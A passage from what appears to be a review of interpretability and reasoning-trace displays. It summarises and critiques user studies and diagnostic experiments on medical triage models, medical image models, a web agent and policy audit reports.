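The student could not tell whether this reflected a general tendency in the model. Finding out would have taken many prompts and a way to summarise the results. Another participant did generate many variants, but ended up with more graphs than they could read. The format was also an obstacle. Ten of the 13 participants had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and participants struggled to connect the rows and columns to the model's residual stream. Many were also surprised that the model makes a prediction at every token of the prompt.

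After the workshop, some students felt more able to explain how a model produces text and others felt less able. Those whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction, which is plausible, but they did not test the students' knowledge.

Ten students from a later cohort then spent two hours with the first complete version of PatchLens. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their scores ranged from 32.5 to 75 and averaged 51.9, below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. The students needed outside guidance to use the interface. Two lost confidence in the tool when a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. The team fixed that bug and moved the instructions into the tool. Two students called the screen crowded, but the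 team kept the dense grid because it shows how a prediction develops across the layers.

### A randomised comparison

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to a PatchLens tutorial and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an older browser tool that uses GPT-2 to explain a model's architecture. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

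| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The PatchLens group answered 1.22 fewer questions correctly than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. A substantial advantage for PatchLens on this test is therefore unlikely, but the result does not establish that Transformer Explainer teaches more or that the tools are equally good. The study was large enough to reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions.

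The size of the gap also depends on how the data are analysed. One question used the term "weights", which appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens lessons. Leaving out that question reduces the gap to 0.91 questions out of 12. Restoring six participants whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for enrolment irregularities, reduces the original gap to 0.54. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in AI at the start. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't measure how much either group learned.

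The choice of questions matters more for diagnosing errors. To keep the comparison fair, the test covered only material that either tool could teach. It did not ask participants to interpret a grid or say what could be concluded from a patch, so it reveals little about whether they had learned to use evidence from inside a model.

The PatchLens group answered 57% of the questions correctly and the other group 67%, but the two groups rated their own understanding almost equally. When the researchers converted the ratings to percentages, the PatchLens group's ratings were on average 4.8 percentage points above its accuracy, and the other group's were 10.5 points below. A rating of 3 out of 5 does not have to mean 50% correct, so these differences don't show that one group was overconfident and the other modest.

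The gap was widest on the topics where the PatchLens group scored lowest, including the difference between a model being confident and being correct, which matters to anyone reading a grid shaded by probability. Self-ratings were somewhat informative, since people in both groups who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, but 15 of the 61 people gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics.

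The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. This is partly because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt and its lessons invited people to try their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example. Many users kept the form of a lesson's question and changed the content. For example, one lesson's prompt referred to an earlier conversation about the user's favourite colour, to show that the model has access only to what is in the prompt, and a participant rewrote it to be about pets.

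PatchLens users also reported slightly lower mental demand, but their average usability score was 59.1, still below the benchmark. They complained more often than Transformer Explainer users about operating the interface, and less often about jargon (10% against 45%). One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging cells and doubted that it had ever worked. Lincroft and colleagues point out that when a patch leaves the answer unchanged, a beginner cannot tell whether this is a real finding or the result of a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool.

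### Making a long trace readable

PatchLens displays activations. ReTrace and ReasonDiag instead display the reasoning that the model writes.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning traces as harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries or explanations written afterwards. The same traces were the most useful for training other models, so text that is good for training may be hard for people to read.

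*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort each DeepSeek-R1 trace into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and revising it, and giving the final answer. Gemini also summarised each phase. One display shows the phases as coloured blocks that fill the screen, and the other shows them on a timeline, where a phase's length reflects its number of steps. In both, clicking a phase reveals smaller stages and then the original text.

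Eighteen participants used the raw text and both displays, with a different problem for each. The researchers varied the order and which problem went with which display. The problems were a school mathematics question, a reading question about a medieval war and a logic puzzle about four houses.

| Measure | Raw text | Timeline | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median quality of strategy summary, 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
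| Median error in estimated share of checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Median ease, out of 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Median workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |

Participants improved most at estimating how much of the trace was checking. This is the least surprising result, because both displays show that share on the screen and participants were probably reading it off. In two of the three traces the true figures were 65.3% and 88.3%, and rounding either to a whole number gives an error of exactly 0.3 points. Writing a good summary of the strategy is better evidence of comprehension, although Gemini's summaries helped participants with that too.

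The displays did not help people judge whether the answer was right. There was almost no room for improvement, because the problems were easy to check and nearly everyone could judge the answer from the raw text. The displays also did not save a significant amount of time, but they reduced effort. The timeline was significantly easier than raw text, and the blocks involved a significantly lower workload. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the displays. Several were surprised by how much of the reasoning was re-checking, and one noticed that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase.

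### Following an error back to its source

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) marked reasoning steps that may be wrong. They first surveyed nine experienced users, who read a trace containing errors and tried to explain the errors. The users found the text long and repetitive, and several lost track of which statements supported which conclusions. Users checked claims by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

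The resulting tool, ReasonDiag, uses a language model to split a trace into sentences, pick out those with a checkable claim, and list the earlier statements that each one depends on. It then runs two tests:

- For factual errors, a fact-checking program searches the web for evidence. ReasonDiag flags a claim if the sources contradict it, disagree with each other or cannot be found.
- For logical errors, a language model translates the step and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 checks whether the step follows. Even a small unstated assumption triggers a flag.

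Both tests are designed to flag too much. The researchers compared the flags with human judgements of 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 traces. On average, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors in a trace, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5, asked directly for a verdict on each sentence, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. About 44% of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from its own mistakes spreading. When it wrongly flagged an important early statement, it often flagged many of the later steps that relied on that statement.

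The interface places all the steps along a line and draws red arcs from flagged steps to the later steps they affect. A second view groups the steps into summarised sections, and a third shows the original text. Clicking a flagged step shows the evidence against it, or the premises it doesn't follow from.

One participant, a mathematics undergraduate with little knowledge of AI, used these views on a 97-step solution to an arithmetic problem. She filtered the display to show only the final answer, which was outlined in red because it depended on a flagged step. She followed the red path back to a subtraction where the model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands but had not reduced the thousands digit. She also noticed flagged steps with no long arcs after them. In the text of those steps, the model reached impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and went back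 to change earlier digits.

A language model generated the path she followed by reading the text. The path shows that the written answer builds on the faulty subtraction, but finding out whether correcting the subtraction changes the answer would require another test, such as resampling from that step.

A machine learning student who examined a trace about baseball statistics found that the model first expressed doubt about a figure it recalled, with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established fact a few steps later without new evidence. The model had also gathered facts about another player but abandoned them before making the comparison.

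Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. They rated it lower, at 5.44, for how clearly it showed errors spreading, and one participant could not tell which steps were connected when many lines crossed. Finding the cause of a logical error still took considerable thought.

These ratings cannot show that ReasonDiag works better than reading the text, because no group worked from the text alone. Both test traces contained real errors, so the study also didn't test what people do when ReasonDiag flags several steps in a correct trace. That would be useful to know, since most of its flags are false alarms.

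### Whether people rely on the right answers

Two larger experiments in 2026 included wrong answers and measured how people responded to them. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people an AI assistant and ten reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. One group saw only the assistant's answers, another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning before choosing whether to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems so that the assistant was right on exactly half of them, which means copying every answer would have given a score of 5 out of 10.

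| Measure | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries of the reasoning increased trust without improving scores. This comparison is better controlled than the one for full reasoning because both groups used GPT-5, although the summary group also had to rate the reasoning after every problem. People who saw the full reasoning did worse, but they used gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 does not reveal its full reasoning, and they had to press a button to see the answer. The two models were equally accurate on these problems, but the lower score could still be due to gpt-oss-20b's writing style, the extra step or the length of the text.

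All three groups believed they had solved about eight problems, and participants' estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. On a 100-point scale, they were only about 5 to 7 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text itself is unlikely to improve self-assessment, and suggest that interfaces prompt users to give their own reasoning first.

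In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether drawing the reasoning as a graph helps. The graphs' nodes are short statements, and lines show which statements support or oppose others. GPT-5.4 wrote the arguments to justify answers the researchers had chosen, right or wrong, so the graphs do not record how a model reached an answer. A text version presented the same content under headings and bullet points. Each of the 204 participants answered 15 questions, saw an argument after each answer, and could then change their answer. Five of the arguments supported wrong answers.

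On verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, graphs made people 14.4 percentage points less likely to follow wrong arguments. The benefit came from the hard questions, where the reduction was 19.9 points, and seemed to be concentrated among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. On visual puzzles, which involve completing a pattern of shapes, graphs made people 18.6 points more likely to reject correct arguments and 23.3 points less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a graph of statements takes attention away from the picture people need to check.

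Participants were less satisfied with graphs than with text on the verbal puzzles, where graphs helped, and more satisfied with graphs on the visual puzzles, where text worked better. Choosing a format by satisfaction alone would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for both kinds of puzzle. Some verbal-puzzle participants said they stopped trusting the AI once the graph exposed a mistake.

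Teaching people how models work may not solve the problem. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how a chatbot works and its limits did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its correct ones. But they also cite Clerc and colleagues, whose two-hour workshop helped students judge a model's responses more accurately.

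None of these experiments tested whether seeing activations helps a person find an error that they would miss in the text. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose testing displays that include internal measurements against a control group that sees the same transcript without them. They also recommend showing some users shuffled measurements. If these users are as confident and make the same decisions as those who see the real measurements, then users are not relying on the information in the real measurements.

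## Use in clinical, audit and software-agent error diagnosis

Diagnosing a real failure takes a readable display, but someone also has to connect the display to the error, change something, and check that the error has gone. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried parts of this process on missed medical emergencies, misread scans, policy reports and a web-browsing agent. The models in these studies mostly gave short answers, so the studies provide more evidence about displays of internal states than about displays of long reasoning.

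### From a failed answer to a retest

These attempts share a workflow, which in its full form has six steps:

1. Find a failed answer and decide how to recognise a correct one.
2. Build a matched contrast, usually a nearly identical input that the model handles correctly.
3. Measure the difference between the two runs and plot it as a grid.
4. Form a hypothesis about what the bright cells contribute to the error.
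5. Intervene on those cells in failing runs, and count both the errors this fixes and the correct answers it breaks.
6. Retest on new cases and reworded prompts, with random cells for comparison.

In the jacket problem, the contrast might be a reworded version of the problem that the model answers correctly. The hypothesis might be that one attention head fails to carry the discount to the price calculation, and the intervention might be to amplify that head.

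The two counts in step 5 matter because most models are right more often than wrong. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, an edit that fixes 20% of its errors but breaks 5% of its correct answers will fix 20 answers and break 45.

### Maps of medical knowledge

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) used four methods to map the layers where five open models handle ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. For activation patching, they used pairs such as a 75-year-old with memory problems, where the expected cause is dementia, and a 5-year-old with the same problems, where it is epilepsy. For layer removal, they skipped one layer at a time and had GPT-4o rate how much the reply deteriorated. The other two methods measured how well activations for related terms clustered and how sensitive the output was to each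 layer's weights.

In the map for Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, age is in layers 0 to 5 and drugs are in layers 15 to 45. Diseases are in layers 0 to 5 or possibly 27 to 37, depending on the method. Most medical knowledge seems to be in the first half of this model, but most of the analyses of Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B pointed to the second half, so a map of one model doesn't reliably show where knowledge is in another.

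The maps also look more definite than the measurements behind them. For three of the four methods, Marinescu and colleagues marked layers whose smoothed scores were in the top quarter, and some layers would meet that rule even if the scores were noise. Removing a layer can damage a model's general language ability, so a worse answer about lupus does not show that the layer stored medical facts. For drug doses, the best layer's average recovery was 2.64 in Llama and 7.33 (± 12.29) in Qwen. Scores so far above 1 suggest that the clean and corrupted runs hardly differed on some prompts.

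Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check the maps against. They recommend fine-tuning a model or removing biases at the marked layers, but they did not try this. Hase and colleagues found that tracing scores did not predict where an edit would work, which is a reason to doubt the recommendation. The Marinescu project began with a general question about knowledge instead of a failed answer, and it ended without testing its hypothesis.

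### Missed emergencies in clinical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether four methods could correct models that miss urgent medical cases. Physicians classed 144 of the 400 cases as hazards, such as drug interactions and obstetric emergencies, and 256 as routine. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme.

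One of the two models, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. It detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), while the other, the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 7B, detected 65 (45%).

Qwen's internal states separated hazards from routine cases much better than its replies did. A probe at layer 23 classified 96% of all 400 cases correctly, compared with 70% for the model. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random hazard above a random routine case, was 0.982, where guessing would give 0.5. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's 45% detection rate from this figure and report a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points. The share of cases classified correctly is a fairer comparison, because a detection rate depends on how readily the model recommends urgent care and AUROC does not.

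Even this gap is partly due to how the researchers scored the replies. They counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor". Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. With a broader list, its detection rate rose from 45% to 73%.

The dataset's make-up may also have helped the probe. The physician-written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, and the half made up of real messages contained 188 of the 256 routine cases. A classifier based only on which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, so most of the separation was available before the model had done much processing.

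The table gives the main results of the attempts at correction. The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard-related concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, logit lens with "activation patching" | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
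| Qwen, probing with a steering direction | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Turning off hazard-related concepts worked no better than turning off random ones. The hazard-related concepts had almost the same average activation in detected and missed cases (0.053 and 0.051), so there was little difference to correct.

Basu and colleagues found 3,695 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to their usual level in detected cases changed no verdict. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the result would look the same if the edit had never taken effect. The procedure replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which would normally alter at least a few replies, yet nothing changed even with random features or at double strength.

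The researchers used the logit lens to track six words, including "911" and "emergency", at the last token of the prompt. In the final layer, the words' average rank was 13,380 for detected hazards and 16,370 for missed ones, out of about 152,000 tokens. Such low ranks are unsurprising because this position predicts the first word of the reply, and a reply that recommends calling 911 rarely begins with "911". The ranks for detected and missed hazards differed most at layer 22, so the researchers intervened there.

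They averaged the activations for detected hazards and for missed hazards, then added the difference between the averages, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream. They call this step activation patching, although it does not copy an activation from a matched run. The table gives the result at strength 5. At strength 1, the step corrected 6 missed hazards but caused the model to miss 6 that it had detected before.

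The last method in the table adds a similar difference at layer 23, where the probe did best. At strength 1, it did no better than a random direction. It gave the study's best result at strength 10, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, a random direction did more harm than good, which suggests the improvement is at least partly real.

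### Why finding the hazard did not correct the reply

One possible reason is that the model represents the hazard without using it. The edit may also have missed the positions that mattered, because Basu and colleagues trained the probe on activations averaged over all input tokens but steered only the last token.

The steering direction runs from missed hazards towards detected ones, so it represents something different from the probe direction, which separates hazards from routine cases. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.50, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Using a single average direction also assumes that every miss has the same cause, although a model might miss a drug interaction and an obstetric emergency for different reasons.

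The counts in the table leave out the routine cases, where false alarms would appear. False alarms matter as much as corrections, because an edit that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would correct every miss and lose no existing detection. The researchers also calculated the steering direction from the same hazards they then tried to correct, so the study did not test the intervention on new cases. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends likely misses to a person. This would require reliable detection but not a way to correct the model's errors.

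### Misleading text and missing evidence in medical images

The triage study compared averages over unrelated patients. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) created matched contrasts by causing errors in models that answer questions about medical images. They added a sentence supporting the wrong answer so that the model would ignore the image. They also blacked out the relevant part of the image, making "unknown" the right reply, to make the model answer without enough evidence.

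For the misleading text, the matched run used the same image and question with harmless text. The researchers patched its activations into the misled run one layer at a time, over the eight tokens nearest the answer. In Hulu-Med 4B, patching the middle layers reduced the error most. They then drew a grid of layers against attention heads and removed heads one at a time to find those whose removal reduced the error without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. For the masked images, they weakened whole layers first and then searched for heads in the layers that mattered.

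For each failure, six of Hulu-Med's 1,152 heads were selected and tested on examples not used in the search. VQA-RAD and SLAKE are sets of questions about medical images.

| Test | Original model | Six random heads removed | Six selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed misleading text placed before the question (VQA-RAD) | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Followed misleading text placed before the answer (VQA-RAD) | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
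| Answered "unknown" when the evidence was masked (SLAKE) | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |

Removing the selected heads clearly worked better than removing random ones. Fine-tuning the model on examples of such conflicts lowered the rate in the first row to 22.3%, and combining fine-tuning with head removal lowered it to 10.8%.

How much removing the heads harms ordinary answers is less clear. On questions that the model had originally answered correctly, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 100% to 96.4% without the text-following heads, and to 90.7% without the heads that discourage "unknown". The paper gives two figures for removing six random heads in the SLAKE test, 88.4% in one comparison and 96.9% in another. The selected heads were safer to remove than random ones if the first figure is right, but considerably more harmful to remove if the second is. In the latter case, part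 of the improvement on masked images may reflect a general reluctance to answer.

The retests also gave mixed results. When the researchers added noise to the relevant part of the image instead of masking it, removing the same six heads still raised the share of "unknown" replies by 32 to 34 percentage points. With heads chosen on VQA-RAD, the share of SLAKE cases in which Hulu-Med resisted misleading text rose by 12.4 percentage points, but the gain in another model, InternVL3.5 4B, was only 1.1 points.

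CRAFT completed all six steps, with partial success at the last. This was possible because the researchers knew what had caused each error and could remove that cause. A clinician who finds a wrong diagnosis usually has no matched run with the cause removed to compare it with.

### A web agent that invents page elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that arose naturally. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, carried out tasks on live websites. At each step it received a description of the page and a list of available actions it had to choose from. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla on the car dealer CarMax's site, it tried to type into a search field that was not among the options, although it could have clicked "Shop".

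The researchers used three kinds of display. The first was a logit-lens grid for the position where the agent starts to name a page element. In the hallucinated cases, words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" dominated layers 21 to 27, often with the Chinese word for "search" at layer 24. In the valid cases, the same layers showed words from the page. When it hallucinated, the agent seems to have adopted a generic plan for websites without checking that the page supported it.

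Maps of attention heads and feed-forward blocks were meant to show which components caused the hallucinated actions. Researchers disrupted one component at a time in valid runs, but most disruptions had little effect. Amplifying the feed-forward block at layer 15 produced invalid actions, but these were meaningless strings, whereas the natural hallucinations were plausible phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Disrupting a component can therefore produce invalid actions even if that component did not cause the hallucinations.

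Causal-tracing heatmaps showed which part of the prompt mattered when the agent wrote "Search". Adding noise to the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with about 0.67 for noise in the task description. Restoring the clean state recovered up to 0.36, but this peak was in the last layer, where a state already largely contains the next prediction. The heatmaps showed that the list contributed, but not which feature of it misled the agent. The relevant part of the prompt also varied. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could copy it from its history when the list was corrupted.

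A matched contrast might have narrowed this down. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create one by deleting the action the agent had correctly chosen and running the step again. The agent hallucinated in only 38% of these reruns. One step later, it chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs, and the two runs were often on different web pages. The reruns in which the agent hallucinated might still serve as a contrast for that single step if the researchers replaced the deleted entry with another of equal length to keep the tokens aligned.

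The component maps led to only a weak fix. The best of many combinations amplified all the heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. This corrected 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. At the agent's original error rate, it would fix about three actions in every hundred and break nearly two.

Probes worked better. A probe at the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction at layer 17, just as the agent began to specify the page element, corrected 85% of hallucinations and broke 7% of valid actions. Out of 100 actions, this would fix about 28 and break about 5. When the researchers changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, steering along the same direction corrected only 58% of hallucinations. Both tests were probably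 small, since the percentages fit totals of 41 and 31 hallucinated actions.

Without a matched contrast, the researchers therefore could not complete the diagnosis. They still found a useful intervention, but it lost part of its effect in the retest and did not explain the error. A simple program can also catch this kind of error by comparing the chosen action with the list, so steering would need to work better than rejecting the action and asking the agent to try again.

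### Internal evidence in policy audits

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested what happens when a language model writes reports using measurements of another model's internal states as evidence. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, read 60 passages from laws and other documents on AI governance while Yoo recorded its internal states. Qwen 2.5 7B then wrote ten reports on what each passage required, each using a different selection of evidence, for a total of 600.

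The internal evidence included sparse autoencoder labels, logit-lens words and steering results. The passage evidence was key sentences from the text with short notes. Five reviewers wrote reference answers and scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. Grounding means the main claims rest on specific words in the passage. Misuse means over-interpreting internal evidence or relying on irrelevant items.

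| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage evidence | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone left correctness almost unchanged but made the reports less grounded and less useful. This makes sense because Gemma's internal states cannot establish what a law requires. Part of the rise in misuse of internal evidence was unavoidable, since reports written without that evidence could not misuse it.

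Providing both kinds of evidence gave the highest usefulness score, but the improvement over passage evidence alone was small. The score rose in 17 cases, stayed the same in 40 and fell in 3. The combined evidence had seven times as many items as the passage evidence, so the gain may come from its amount or variety. In a check on 20 of the cases, two reviewers gave the same usefulness score only 53% of the time.

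The most worrying result came when the writing model was given mismatched evidence, meaning internal evidence from another case. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The model could still read the passage, so it often reached a sound conclusion and then cited the mismatched evidence in support. In one report on Chinese rules for recommendation algorithms, it correctly identified a duty of confidentiality but cited mismatched evidence about transparency. A reader who checked only the conclusions would have missed the problem, and only 3 of the 39 reports included a warning that their evidence was weak.

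The model seems to have cited evidence based on how readable it was. When given only internal evidence, it cited 93% of the available autoencoder labels but only 34% of the logit-lens items and 3% of the steering results. When given mismatched evidence, it cited 96% of the labels. The number of citations is therefore a poor measure of how well a report supports its claims.

Yoo also ran a patching test on Gemma, using short multiple-choice questions about who holds authority and about what a rule obliges or permits. A location passed only if its recovery clearly exceeded that of random locations. For the questions about obligation, the last token of the prompt passed at layers 7 and 8, with recoveries of 0.20 and 0.14. No location passed for the questions about authority. Layer 10 also passed when the answer options were reversed, but no location passed when the prompt was reworded.

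The estimates are imprecise because there were only six pairs of prompts for each kind of question, and the 95% interval at layer 7 runs from 0.03 to 0.40. Yoo interprets the result as a late signal connected with choosing the answer, not a stable representation of obligation. The signal's position at the last token fits this interpretation better than its depth does, since layers 7 and 8 are in the first third of Gemma's 26 layers. The patching work ended with the retest, and nobody tried to use it to correct a wrong answer.

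### Specialist terms in medicine and materials science

There is little evidence of natural scientists using these displays on reasoning models. The closest case is *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026), by researchers in statistics and computer science. It compares the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. Both models answered with a single letter and wrote no chain of thought.

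The medical model did worse than the general model on medical terms. It chose the right definition in 74.1% of cases, compared with 76.1%. It scored 53.1% at judging whether a word in a medical note was jargon, while the general model scored 58.8%. In 367 of the 368 judgements that the medical model got wrong and the general model got right, the medical model had called an ordinary word jargon.

Keng and Sun compared the models using heatmaps that show how often each attention head or feed-forward block would pick the right option if its direct contribution to the output were the only one. The two models' heatmaps looked much alike, and the same four components ranked highest for definitions in both. They concluded that medical training had made the model rely more on the components that favour calling a word jargon, rather than moving the knowledge of jargon to other components.

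They tested this by learning a new weight for each component from training questions. On separate test questions, the reweighted medical model did as well as the general one, but learning the weights required questions with known answers. Some of the components also helped to identify jargon in abstracts of materials science papers. Nearly all the errors that only the medical model made on this jargon task were false alarms, so requiring stronger evidence before calling a word jargon might have corrected many of them without any map of the components.
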